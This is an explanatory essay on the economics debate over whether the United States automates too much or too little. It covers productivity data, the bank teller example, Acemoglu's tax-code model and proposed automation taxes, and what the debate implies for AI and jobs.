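# Does the United States Have Too Little or Too Much Automation, and What Does the Answer Imply for AI and Jobs?

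## What "too much" and "too little" automation mean

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do. American firms have been automating for two centuries, with looms, tractors, assembly lines and payroll programs. Economists disagree about whether the country now has too much automation or too little.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation...* (2019) that the problem to date was "not too much automation but too little automation." A year later, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who has since won a Nobel prize in economics, and his coauthors Manera and Restrepo argued in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that American automation was excessive, partly because of the tax system.

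These positions conflict less than the wording suggests, because the two sides measure automation against different things.

### Three yardsticks

Furman compared the present with the past, using growth in labor productivity, or output per hour worked. If machines were taking over work unusually fast, firms should need far fewer hours for the same output, and productivity growth should rise. Furman reported that it had instead slowed in 35 of 36 advanced economies, from an average of 2.7 percent a year in 1996–2006 to 1.0 percent in 2006–2016. Mandel (2017) made a similar argument in *Robots Will Save the Economy*, writing that most workers suffered from too little technology and that physical industries had not kept up.

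A judgment that the United States has too much or too little automation can go out of date. Furman's figures end in 2016, and Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that productivity growth has picked up recently, probably for reasons that predate generative AI.

Other writers compare the United States with other countries. ITIF's *The Enterprise Automation Imperative* (2019), from a Washington think tank that favors faster automation, contrasted the West's hesitations with China's commitment to building a highly automated society. Such comparisons usually use robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Acemoglu and colleagues report that American density rose from 25 in 1993 to 200 in 2019, an eightfold increase, but the country could still have trailed a rival that installed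 robots faster. Conversely, a productivity slowdown that hit nearly every rich country is no evidence that the United States fell behind the rest. Robot density also depends on what a country makes, since car plants use many robots and software companies use none.

Acemoglu and his co-authors use neither comparison. By "excessive" they mean that businesses adopt automation "beyond the socially optimal level", and no statistical agency publishes that level. It has to come out of a model. Theirs lines up all the tasks in the economy from 0 to 1, starting with those where machines do best relative to people. Machines do every task up to some threshold, which they call θ, and people do the rest. Automation is a rise in θ. (Buying a better machine for a task that a machine already does is investment, but it leaves θ where it was.)

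All three yardsticks can be expressed in terms of θ. The historical comparison is whether θ is rising faster or slower than it used to. The international comparison is between θ in the United States and θ in China. The social optimum is the value of θ at which automating one more task would no longer make society better off. Automation is excessive if θ is above that value, so a country can automate more slowly than it did in the past and still automate too much. Acemoglu and colleagues think this happens because taxes favor equipment over labor, which makes it profitable for firms to automate even where machines barely lower costs ("so-so automation").

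Acemoglu has since argued both that AI will automate work slowly and that the AI industry is far too focused on automation. In his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. He would rather see tools that help workers, such as software that predicts where a teacher's students will struggle.

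The argument for "too little" automation also has a gap. Furman's evidence is about pace, but "too little" is a judgment about what would be better. To get from one to the other, he has to assume that more automation would have brought gains that outweighed its harms. He does assume this ("We need more productivity growth") and proposes policies to spread the gains, but someone could accept all his productivity figures and still reject that assumption.

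### How automation changes the demand for labor

A task is a unit of work within a job. Most jobs combine many tasks, so a machine can take over part of a job without eliminating it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) raises this possibility about AI. A bank teller, for instance, counts cash, accepts checks, confirms identities, answers questions about accounts and sometimes sells the bank's other products. Automated teller machines (ATMs), which arrived in the 1970s, could count cash and accept some checks.

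What happened next is a standard example in labor economics. The version here comes from Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), which draws on research by James Bessen.

Between 1988 and 2004, banks cut the average number of tellers per branch by more than a third. This is the displacement effect, in which demand for labor falls when machines take over tasks.

But a branch with fewer tellers is cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent, helped by deregulation that allowed banks to expand. This is the productivity effect. Automation lowers costs, people buy more of the product (here, banking at a nearby branch), and demand for labor rises. Two-thirds as many tellers per branch, multiplied by 1.4 times as many branches, gives about 93 percent of the original number of tellers, so the two effects nearly canceled out.

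With less cash to handle, tellers also became salespeople, getting to know customers and introducing them to credit cards, loans and investments. Economists use the term "new tasks" for work that technology creates and that people do at first. Selling loans fits this definition only loosely, because it was new to most tellers but not to banking. Data labeling and web design fit it better.

Over the whole period from 1980 to 2010, teller employment rose from about 500,000 to about 550,000, even though the number of ATMs quadrupled between 1995 and 2010. (The labor force grew faster, so tellers became a smaller share of it.)

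Bank branches then began to close. Adams and Sherlund (2025), in *Where's The Bank?*, count a 19 percent decline between 2014 and 2024. Tellers held only 339,200 jobs in 2025, according to *Tellers*, an entry in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbook, and the bureau projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. It explains that customers who deposit checks by phone have less reason to visit a branch, and that video kiosks and more capable ATMs reduce the number of tellers each branch needs. ATMs and online banking are both automation, but ATMs had increased the number of branches by making them cheaper, while online banking reduced it by making them less necessary.

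Autor warned against treating tellers as the typical case. The strength of the productivity effect depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. If a machine halves the labor needed for each unit, sales must double to keep everyone in the industry at work. Food sales didn't grow enough to keep farm workers employed, because people can eat only so much, and the share of American workers in agriculture fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. But households could spend what they saved on food elsewhere, so the productivity effect can create jobs in industries unrelated to the one that automated.

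The three effects also change the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, in different ways. Displacement lowers it, because income that used to go to workers now goes to the owners of machines. The productivity effect raises the demand for labor but doesn't undo that shift. New tasks undo it through what Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the reinstatement effect. They show that in their framework this effect always raises both the labor share and the demand for labor. In American non-farm private businesses, the labor share fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Pay can rise even as the labor share falls. If output per worker grows by 30 percent and wages by 15 percent, workers are better off but their share is smaller.

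Acemoglu and Restrepo also used industry data to estimate the strength of each effect. They attributed the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. If they are right, machines were taking over tasks faster while productivity growth slowed, so the productivity figures understate the pace of automation. This complicates Furman's reading of the record. The two sides therefore disagree about how fast automation has advanced as well as how much would be best, and part of the dispute is over which statistic measures its pace better.

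### Employment, output and productivity

Much of the argument about automation and jobs rests on one equation:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

If average hours stay the same, output per worker grows at the same rate as labor productivity. By definition, then, employment growth roughly equals output growth minus productivity growth.

Suppose productivity grows by 2 percent a year for ten years. In the table, output, output per worker and employment all start at 100.

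| Output growth per year | Output after ten years | Output per worker after ten years | Employment after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110.5 | 121.9 | 90.6 |
| 2% | 121.9 | 121.9 | 100.0 |
| 3% | 134.4 | 121.9 | 110.2 |

Productivity rises equally fast in every row. Employment falls by more than 9 percent in one case and rises by more than 10 percent in another, entirely because output changes by different amounts.

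American history has examples of both. According to an essay in City Journal, a policy magazine, productivity across the economy rose by 99 percent between 1947 and 1972, so 50 workers could do what had taken 100. The same share of the population was working in 1972 as in 1947, because output had kept up with productivity. In the essay's figures for manufacturing, productivity grew by 3.1 percent a year and output by 3.6 percent from 1950 to 2000, and employment rose from 14 million to 17 million. From 2000 to 2016, productivity grew at nearly the same rate, 3.3 percent, but output growth dropped to 1.1 percent, and employment fell to 12 million.

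A much-cited report from Ball State University attributed 88 percent of the job losses to automation, but its method holds output fixed and so will find large losses in any period of rising productivity. The report calculated that making the goods of 2010 at the productivity of 2000 would have taken 20.9 million workers, while factories employed 12.1 million. City Journal applied the same method to the 1960s and got a loss of 7 million factory jobs to automation, in a decade when factory employment rose.

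The essay's own conclusion, that slow output growth was to blame, has a similar weakness. It is correct as accounting, but the equation does not show why output grew slowly. The cause could have been imports, a recession, or customers already having enough of some goods, such as washing machines.

Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, gives a version of the equation that compares manufacturing with the rest of the private sector, and cautions that such identities cannot establish causes. One difficulty is that output and productivity are not independent. Higher productivity lowers prices, which raises sales and therefore output, so an analyst cannot change one term and assume the other stays fixed.

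Productivity can also rise without any automation. Suppose an industry has two plants with 100 workers each. One plant makes 100 units a year and the other makes 300, so the average is 2 units per worker. Cheap imports then close the weaker plant, leaving 100 workers who make 300 units, an average of 3. Measured productivity has risen by 50 percent, output has fallen by only 25 percent, and half the jobs are gone. Someone who treated productivity growth as a measure of automation would blame machines for most of the job losses, even though imports caused all of them.

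Measurement is also a problem, because statisticians rightly count a faster computer as more output even though the factory that makes it may be no more automated than before. Houseman finds that computers and electronics, only about 13 percent of manufacturing value added, drove most of manufacturing's apparent strength. Without them, productivity growth in manufacturing was generally no higher, or only somewhat higher, than in the private sector as a whole.

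### Lost occupations, lower employment and lower wages

When people say that automation "takes away jobs," they may mean that an occupation shrinks, that fewer people work in total, or that people keep working but for less money. They often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

An occupation can shrink while total employment grows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 13 percent fewer bank tellers by 2035 but 3 percent more jobs overall. Autor notes that farm work nearly vanished during the twentieth century while the share of Americans with jobs rose. A shrinking occupation also need not mean mass layoffs. The bureau expects 44,700 teller jobs to disappear over the decade, but it also expects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or move to other work, so banks could make much of the reduction by leaving some of those openings unfilled.

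The distinction matters for reading Furman's recent remarks on AI. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman worries about "certain pockets of the labor market" and about people who deny the risks. This is consistent with his older view that the country had automated too little, because his concern is about parts of the labor market rather than all of it, and the older view assessed automation up to 2016 rather than predicting the effects of AI.

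The unemployment rate can stay low during a long decline in employment because it leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. Among American men aged 25 to 54, the share working or looking for work fell from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent in 2016. Furman thinks automation may explain part of that decline, and globalization likely contributed too.

Automation can lower wages even if it does not reduce employment. In a simple labor market, pay adjusts until nearly everyone who wants a job has one, and for some workers that means lower pay. Furman worried that people might keep their jobs only because they were willing to accept less. Between 1975 and 2016, the earnings of Americans with a high school degree fell from over 70 percent of what college graduates earned to just over 50 percent. For men with only a high school diploma, pay also fell in absolute terms. Their real wages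 dropped by 6 percent between 1980 and 2017, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, while GDP per person doubled.

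## The case that the United States automates too little

In the long run, people can consume more without working longer only if they produce more per hour. Machines are one of the main ways to do that, so economists who want faster automation usually begin their case with productivity growth. Output per hour doubles in 26 years at 2.7 percent annual growth, the earlier rate in Furman's figures, but takes 70 years to double at the later rate of 1.0 percent.

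### Furman's argument and his reservation

Furman presented his chapter at a 2017 conference on the economics of AI and published it in 2019. He agreed that official statistics miss many benefits of digital technology, such as free search engines and email. But he argued that this doesn't explain the productivity slowdown, because the statistics also missed such benefits before 2006, while the web and mobile phones were spreading. Productivity had also slowed in industries whose output is easy to measure.

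Furman also cited evidence that automation raises growth. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels estimated that robots added 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, a little over a tenth of total growth. Furman thought robots and AI had not done more because they were still a tiny part of life compared with housing, retail, education and health care.

But Furman did not expect more automation to be painless. He worried that "this time could be the same" as recent decades, when high school graduates fell further behind college graduates in pay and a growing share of men aged 25 to 54 left the labor force. Optimists often cite the past as reassurance, arguing that AI will resemble earlier technologies, which destroyed some jobs and created others.

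Furman expected future automation to hit the same people. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had estimated that 44 percent of jobs held by people without a high school degree used highly automatable skills, compared with 1 percent of jobs held by college graduates. Economists usually reply that displaced workers find new jobs in the long run. Furman warned that the "short run" could last for decades, because some workers would lack the training for the new jobs or fail to find them. Men's labor force participation had been falling by nearly 0.2 percentage points a year, and another 25 years at that rate would lower it by almost 5 more points.

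Furman did not think technology made rising inequality or men's falling labor force participation inevitable. Other rich countries had similar technological change, yet inequality had risen more in the United States, and men's participation had fallen more steeply there than almost anywhere else. He concluded that with better policies the country could have more automation and share the gains more widely.

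### Gordon and Atkinson on the causes of the slowdown

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that productivity growth slowed because recent inventions raised it less than earlier ones did. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon 2012) divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam and railroads, the second electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, and the third computers and the internet. Gordon credits the second with most of the 80 years of fairly rapid productivity growth before 1972. The third produced only a short revival, from 1996 to 2004.

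Gordon's explanation is that computers replaced much tedious clerical labor in the 1970s and 1980s. Inventors after 2000 concentrated on entertainment and communication devices, which do little to save labor. In the Daily Herald's *View* column, Clive Crook summarizes Gordon as believing that replacing human labor with machines is the key to higher living standards and is happening too slowly. Crook thought Gordon was underrating the internet, which was still young and could support many later inventions.

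Gordon and Martin Feldstein of Harvard disagreed in 2017 about the slowdown in productivity growth. Feldstein thought official figures might understate growth by as much as 2 percentage points a year, because they miss new products and improvements in quality. Gordon answered this kind of criticism much as Furman had, by arguing that the figures had always missed such things and probably missed more when cars replaced horses. He also pointed out that productivity growth had slowed even more in Western Europe and Japan, which suggests a common cause. If he is right, specifically American obstacles, such as regulation, can explain only part of the slowdown.

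Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, agrees that productivity growth is too slow but is far more hopeful about technology. ITIF's *Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014) attacked Gordon for "dismissing the potential of technology to drive productivity." In ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), Atkinson and John Wu argued that rich countries' biggest economic challenge was too little labor-market churn, and therefore too little productivity growth. They defined churn as how much the mix of occupations changes, and found it at a historic low.

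They want more disruption because they think most new jobs have come from the productivity effect, in which people with more to spend create work for nurses, cashiers and others in existing occupations. By their count, technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850. Acemoglu and Restrepo, by contrast, give new tasks a central role in job creation.

Low churn is weak evidence of slow automation, though. Atkinson and Wu themselves note that occupations grow and shrink for other reasons. For example, the number of child-care workers rose as more parents took jobs. Machines can also take over part of a job without adding to churn.

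### Manufacturing jobs and output

Anyone who wants more automation has to answer the fear that it will destroy more factory jobs. The City Journal essay attributes the job losses after 2000 to slow output growth. By its calculation, if output had kept growing at its earlier pace, manufacturers would have needed 18 million workers in 2016 instead of the 12 million they employed, even with the same productivity gains.

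The essay also cites production workers' share of manufacturing employment, which fell from 87 percent in 1947 to 71 percent in 1982 but was still 70 percent in 2016. It argues that this share should have kept falling if automation had been eliminating production jobs unusually fast. The evidence is suggestive, but software can also replace office staff, and the share would hold steady if firms cut both groups at the same rate.

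The essay attributes the slow growth of output to environmental regulation, unions, safety-net programs that discourage work, schools that neglect vocational training, and trade deficits.

Some of its evidence for these causes is thin. It cites studies finding that stricter rules under the Clean Air Act slowed the creation of new plants by 26 to 45 percent in more polluted regions, but companies may have built some of those plants elsewhere in the country. It also notes that all the net job losses over four decades were in unionized manufacturing, while nonunion employment grew. That doesn't show that unions drove the jobs away, because if a factory's workers left their union and kept working, the figures would show a loss of union jobs and an equal gain in nonunion ones.

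### Obstacles and remedies

ITIF's *A Time to Act*, a 2025 report on robots by Atkinson and two colleagues, is more directly about what holds automation back. American manufacturing ranked ninth in the world for robot density in 2022, and only 8.3 percent of manufacturing firms used robots at all. ITIF blames several things:

- American tax law treats equipment purchases less generously than the law in some competing countries. (Acemoglu and colleagues say that American taxes favor equipment too much. Both claims can be true, because ITIF compares countries while Acemoglu and colleagues compare equipment with labor.)
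- Small manufacturers often lack the cash or expertise to install robots, and many are wary of the risk.
- Workplace safety standards make it harder to try out new kinds of robots.
- Americans worry more about losing jobs to robots, which ITIF thinks has weakened political support for them.
- China subsidizes both the companies that make robots and the firms that buy them. The average subsidy for a purchase is 17.5 percent of the price.

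Atkinson and Wu warned in the magazine Brink that exaggerated fears of unprecedented disruption could make the public and policymakers wary of innovation just when they should encourage it.

ITIF wants a tax credit for machinery and tens of billions of dollars for robotics, but it doubts that Congress would fund them. It therefore makes 23 cheaper recommendations, including loans and demonstrations for small manufacturers, more flexible safety standards and better programs for displaced workers. It opposes any return to a National Science Foundation policy that limited one robotics program to machines that complement workers. It also wants a minimum wage of at least $12 an hour, because higher wages make machines a better investment.

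ITIF's recommendation to limit imports of Chinese robots would work against its other recommendations, because it would probably make robots more expensive for American factories and so slow adoption. ITIF acknowledges that buyers benefit from cheap Chinese robots but puts the survival of an American robot industry first.

Furman also supports a higher minimum wage, but as a way to raise pay. He recommends encouraging innovation through basic research and sound rules on privacy, cybersecurity and competition. He recommends helping workers through education, job-search assistance, more progressive taxes and stronger collective bargaining. He opposes replacing the safety net with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Most of the money in existing programs goes to the poorer half of the population, so spreading the same amount over everyone would leave poor people with less.

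His support for collective bargaining puts him at odds with City Journal, which lists unions among the causes of industrial decline.

### Their views in 2025 and 2026

AI has changed Furman's view of automation less than his view of which jobs machines can do. In 2017 he thought that people kept a substantial advantage in creativity and general intelligence, and that the less educated faced most of the risk. In November 2026 he wrote that about ten people with AI could do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of about 35, many of them professors or future PhDs. In a podcast interview, *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (Furman 2026), he discusses a system he built that turned one typed sentence into a paper in three hours.

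If he is right, education protects workers less than it did in the data he used in 2017. He now thinks the nature of the job matters more. People who spend their time in meetings, building coalitions or testifying to Congress are safer than people who write analyses and email them to someone else.

He remains optimistic about productivity. In July 2026 he told Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, that he expected annual growth in labor productivity to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent. That is well short of the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. He estimated that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019.

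Atkinson's think tank, ITIF, still argues that the country is in a "productivity rut." Its *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) attributes the slowdown to a gap between waves of technology, after computers and the internet had spread everywhere and before AI and robots were ready. This account of the past resembles Gordon's, but ITIF expects a new wave. Productivity grew an average of 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown 1.6 percent a year since. ITIF hopes AI will bring growth back toward the earlier rate.

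ITIF also argues that AI that replaces workers raises productivity more than AI that assists them, because the replaced workers can all produce something else. It calculates that if AI were to automate half of all jobs, income per person would double from $73,400 to $146,800. The doubling requires displaced workers to find new jobs, and the long decline in men's labor force participation is a reason to doubt that they all would.

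Gordon has bet Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who expects large gains from digital technology, that productivity growth in private nonfarm business will average no more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029. The newsletter essay *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) says that Brynjolfsson is not yet claiming victory. Furman puts average labor productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 2.1 percent. If that figure uses the same measure as the bet, growth would have to slow to about 1.25 percent a year through 2029 for Gordon to win.

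Other supporters of faster automation disagree about whether AI's gains have arrived. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, accepts that AI has played little or no part in the recent upturn but expects it to contribute in the future. Compton (2026), in *AI could unleash 'single greatest productivity revolution' if Washington avoids overreach*, reports that Stephen Moore, co-founder of the group Unleash Prosperity, thinks the productivity revolution is already under way. The evidence favors Pethokoukis, since Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only small effects on aggregate productivity so far.

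### What slow productivity growth can prove

Slow productivity growth could mean that firms automated too little, or that they automated plenty and gained little from it. A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tell these apart:

reduction in total costs ≈ share of costs in the automated tasks × saving on those tasks

If machines take over tasks that make up 2 percent of an economy's costs and do them 30 percent more cheaply, total costs fall by 0.6 percent. If they instead take over tasks that make up 4 percent of costs but do them only 10 percent more cheaply, total costs fall by 0.4 percent. In the second case, firms automate twice as much work but save less. Economists who worry about so-so automation think something like this has happened.

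Slow growth can also have causes unrelated to automation. The later of Furman's two periods includes the 2008 financial crisis, and Crook thought the crash and its long aftermath were obscuring the effects of new technology.

Gordon argues mostly that recent inventions bring small gains. If they save little labor, subsidies for adopting them will not help much. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, similarly expects disappointing productivity growth from AI, but he attributes it to the kind of work AI automates rather than to weak technology.

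Total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labor and capital, helps somewhat because a firm that buys expensive machines can raise output per hour while saving little overall. Labor productivity then rises, but total factor productivity barely moves. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, describes this gap in the American economy. The gap can be temporary, though. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that a similar gap opened in the 1990s before the technology boom reached full strength.

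Graetz and Michaels estimate that robots raised growth on average, but firms probably installed them first where they were most useful, so the next robots might add less. Examples of worthwhile machines that firms have failed to buy would be better evidence of too little automation. ITIF quotes advisers to Michigan manufacturers who say that digital equipment pays for itself within 1.2 to 2 years at companies with 150 to 200 employees. If such companies aren't buying this equipment because they lack credit or knowledge, the loans and demonstrations that ITIF proposes could bring large gains.

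Yet ITIF also says that one reason few small manufacturers use robots is that the expected return is lower than they require to invest. Where that is the reason, a subsidy would lead them to buy machines that save little.

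## The case that the tax code causes too much automation

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the federal tax code already leads firms to buy machines that save little. Their 2020 paper combines a model of how firms choose between workers and machines with estimates of how heavily the government taxes each.

### Why the last task automated saves almost nothing

In the model, firms give each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper after tax. Machines do the tasks below a threshold, θ, and people do the rest. Long division is far below θ, and comforting a frightened child is far above it.

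A machine's cost advantage over a worker shrinks as tasks get closer to θ, where the two cost the same. The last tasks that firms automate therefore save them almost nothing, yet each still takes work away from someone. This is called so-so automation, and the usual example is self-checkout. Brown, in *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'*, describes the kiosks as replacing workers without increasing productivity. Scanning groceries still takes a person's time, but the customer now does it instead of a cashier.

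Even automation that saves only a little would do no harm if the cost of hiring someone matched the value of that person's time. Taxes on labor raise the cost of hiring above that value.

Suppose a task costs a firm $100 in labor, of which $25 is tax and $75 goes to a worker who would accept no less. A machine could do the task for $98. (Taxes on the machine would be only a couple of dollars at the rates of the 2010s, so the example leaves them out.) The firm buys the machine and saves $2, the government loses $25 in revenue, and the worker breaks even. The tax was a transfer to the government, not a cost to society, so society has spent $98 on a machine to free up time worth $75, a loss of $23.

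This result depends on the displaced worker not finding another job of equal value. If she moves to a job where she produces another $100 of output, society has spent $98 to gain $100, and the firm's decision was right. With these numbers, society breaks even if 92 percent of displaced workers find equally valuable work.

Acemoglu and colleagues allow for some displaced workers finding other work. In one of their scenarios, a policy change prevents machines from displacing 3.3 percent of workers, and employment rises by 1.59 percent, which suggests that roughly half of those workers would have found other work anyway. If half do, the freed time in the example is worth $87.50 on average, still less than the $98 machine.

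They also assume that labor market imperfections would keep employment too low even without taxes. Studies find that workers who lose a job earn 5 to 25 percent less in the long run, which suggests that a job is worth more to workers than the time they give up for it. The paper uses 15 percent, which makes the worker's time in the example worth about $64.

If this is right, a government that holds automation slightly below the level firms choose gives up very little. Suppose a machine saves $1 on the last task automated, $2 on the one before that, and so on. Giving the last two tasks back to people sacrifices $3 of savings, while giving back the last ten sacrifices $55. Each task given back adds about the same amount of employment, so the savings lost per job rise as more tasks are given back.

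The argument has an exception, noted in a footnote. Firms may stop automating because nobody has yet invented a machine for the next task, rather than because people can do it as cheaply. In that case, automating the last task could still save a lot of money, and holding automation back could be a mistake.

### How heavily the government taxes workers and machines

Acemoglu and colleagues put the effective tax on labor at 25.5 percent. Most of that comes from the 15.3 percent payroll tax and an income tax that averages about 10 percent for most earners. People who take a job may also lose disability or unemployment benefits, which works like an additional tax of about 8 percent and brings the total to 33.5 percent.

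The tax on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. Roughly half of the drop from 20 to 10 percent came from changes in when firms can deduct the cost of a machine. Traditionally, a firm deducts the cost over several years, as the machine wears out. Starting in 2002, Congress let firms deduct part of the cost immediately (bonus depreciation), and the 2017 law let them deduct all of it immediately (full expensing).

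Full expensing can cancel the corporate tax on an ordinary investment. Take a firm with a tax rate of 21 percent that buys a machine for $100. The deduction cuts its tax bill by $21, so the machine really costs it $79. If the machine brings in $110 a year later, the firm pays $23.10 in tax and keeps $86.90. That is 10 percent more than $79, the same return it would have earned with no tax at all. (Shareholders may still owe tax on their dividends and capital gains.)

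To find out what the rates should be, the paper assumes that the government needs a fixed amount of revenue and wants to raise it with the least damage. Taxes do less damage when people respond to them less. For capital, the rule is:

t ÷ (1 − t) = R ÷ ε

Here t is the tax rate and R reflects the government's need for revenue. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the supply of capital rises when savers keep 1 percent more of their return. The paper sets it at 0.65, and its results imply that R is about 0.236. Dividing R by ε gives 0.363, which corresponds to a tax rate of 26.65 percent. For labor, the elasticity is 0.70, so the same division gives 0.337. Subtracting about 0.115 to correct for the labor market's imperfections leaves a tax rate of 18.22 percent. The optimal system would therefore tax capital more than labor, the reverse of the current American system.

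### What changing the taxes would do

The table compares the tax system of the 2010s with four alternatives from the paper. Changes in employment and welfare are in percent, and changes in the labor share are in percentage points.

| Policy | Capital tax | Labor tax | Automation tax | Employment | Labor share | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of the 2010s | 10% | 25.5% | none | – | – | – |
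| Optimal taxes | 26.65% | 18.22% | none | +4.02 | +0.78 | +0.38 |
| Automation tax only | 10% | 25.5% | 10.15% | +1.14 | +1.93 | +0.09 |
| Automation tax, lower capital tax | 8.39% | 25.5% | 12.9% | +1.59 | +2.44 | +0.14 |
| Automation tax, lower labor tax | 10% | 24.89% | 13.07% | +1.96 | +2.54 | +0.18 |

Optimal taxes would cut the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent and raise employment by 4.02 percent, but would raise welfare only as much as a 0.38 percent increase in consumption would. The welfare gain is much smaller than the employment gain because people who take jobs give up time they value. If someone gives up $75 worth of time to produce $100 of output, society gains $25. The welfare figure leaves out any benefit from lower inequality, since the model has only one type of worker.

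Most of the employment gain seems to come from the lower tax on labor rather than from reduced automation. The automation tax alone cuts automated tasks by 3.3 percent, nearly as much as optimal taxes do, but raises employment by only 1.14 percent.

Under an automation tax of 10.15 percent, a firm automates a task only if the machine lowers the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent. The tax applies only to machines that do tasks above a chosen cutoff, where people are nearly as cheap as machines. A store might have to pay it on self-checkout machines, while a carmaker would not pay it on a robot that welds car bodies far more cheaply than people can.

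A general tax on capital would apply to both machines, and also to a better welding robot that replaces an older robot and takes no work from anyone. Machines like that tend to help workers because they bring the productivity effect without the displacement effect. This is why one of the policies in the table taxes automation while cutting the tax on capital. If the government could set taxes on labor and capital at their optimal levels, an automation tax would be unnecessary in the model.

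An automation tax would be very hard to administer. In comments published with the paper, Lawrence Katz of Harvard doubted that tax authorities could tell which investments displace workers, since similar pieces of software may either replace people or help them. Eric Zwick of the University of Chicago expected firms to relabel their purchases. Bonus depreciation has already created an industry of consultants who help companies reclassify parts of buildings as equipment.

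A tax on job losses would have problems too. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel 2026) points out that a new company could use machines from the start and never have any workers to replace. When Acemoglu presented his paper at a conference, he agreed that the practicality of an automation tax needed more thought. If it proved impractical, he said, the government could still cut payroll taxes and reduce its subsidies to capital.

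### Would higher taxes on investment hurt workers?

Watson responds for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors lower taxes on investment, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*. He argues that investment raises wages by making workers more productive. He cites Graetz and Michaels, who found that robots had no effect on total hours worked. He also objects that the self-checkout example ignores what cashiers do next, which again concerns the assumption about re-employment. The Tax Foundation estimates with its own model that permanent bonus depreciation and immediate deductions for research would together create 230,000 full-time jobs.

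Acemoglu and colleagues also think that cutting taxes on capital creates jobs, but they object that it is an expensive way to do so. In their model, the cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01 percent, at a cost to the government of $162,851 per job. Spending the same money on lower labor taxes would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at $45,954 per job. To rebut this, Watson would need to show that investment tax breaks create more jobs per dollar than labor tax cuts, but his estimate doesn't compare the two.

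Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato studied the effects of bonus depreciation directly by comparing counties whose industries benefited from it to different degrees. Employment rose by 2 percent more in counties at the 75th percentile of exposure than in those at the 25th, and wages didn't change. Zwick thought such studies might mean that the productivity effect outweighed the displacement effect.

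The county study is strong evidence against the view that tax breaks for equipment destroy jobs overall. It is weaker evidence about so-so automation, because bonus depreciation covers almost all equipment, including tools that help workers, and because some of the new jobs may have come at the expense of other counties. The effects also differ between workers. Zwick cites a study by Tuzel and Zhang, which found that firms that bought more equipment in response to such incentives employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

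Katz argued that a machine that cuts costs by only 2 percent might keep a factory from losing customers to a foreign rival, and so save more jobs than it displaces. He cited research finding that automation in France increased employment in industries that faced international competition but not in others.

A more basic weakness is that the paper calculates the effect of taxes on automation rather than observing it. This disappointed Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Tax rates differ between countries, industries and types of equipment, so he expected researchers to be able to check whether firms automate more where the tax code favors machines more.

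### Does the tax code treat machines and workers equally?

Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, rejects the comparison between taxes on labor and on capital. Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that firms already deduct wages in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct the cost of machines immediately treats the two equally.

Wamhoff and colleagues at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), which favors higher corporate taxes, think expensing biases the tax code toward automation. They compare a company that pays $500,000 for a machine over ten years with one that pays a worker the same amount over the same period. The company that buys the machine can deduct the full cost in the first year, while the employer has to spread its deductions over all ten.

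Michel is right if the company pays cash for the machine, because it spends and deducts the $500,000 in the first year, just as it would with wages. If the company borrows, it can deduct the full price immediately and usually the interest as well, which is better treatment than wages get. Wamhoff and colleagues would limit the interest deduction, and they say that even many supporters of expensing see a problem with combining it with expensing.

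Treating the firm's costs equally also leaves out the taxes that workers pay. The $100 example works the same way whoever bears the payroll tax, because the firm still compares $100 with $98 and the worker still keeps only $75. Michel argues that workers bear the tax through lower take-home pay, so it doesn't make hiring them more expensive. But Michel also accepts that the tax changes workers' behavior, and in the model that change makes employment too low.

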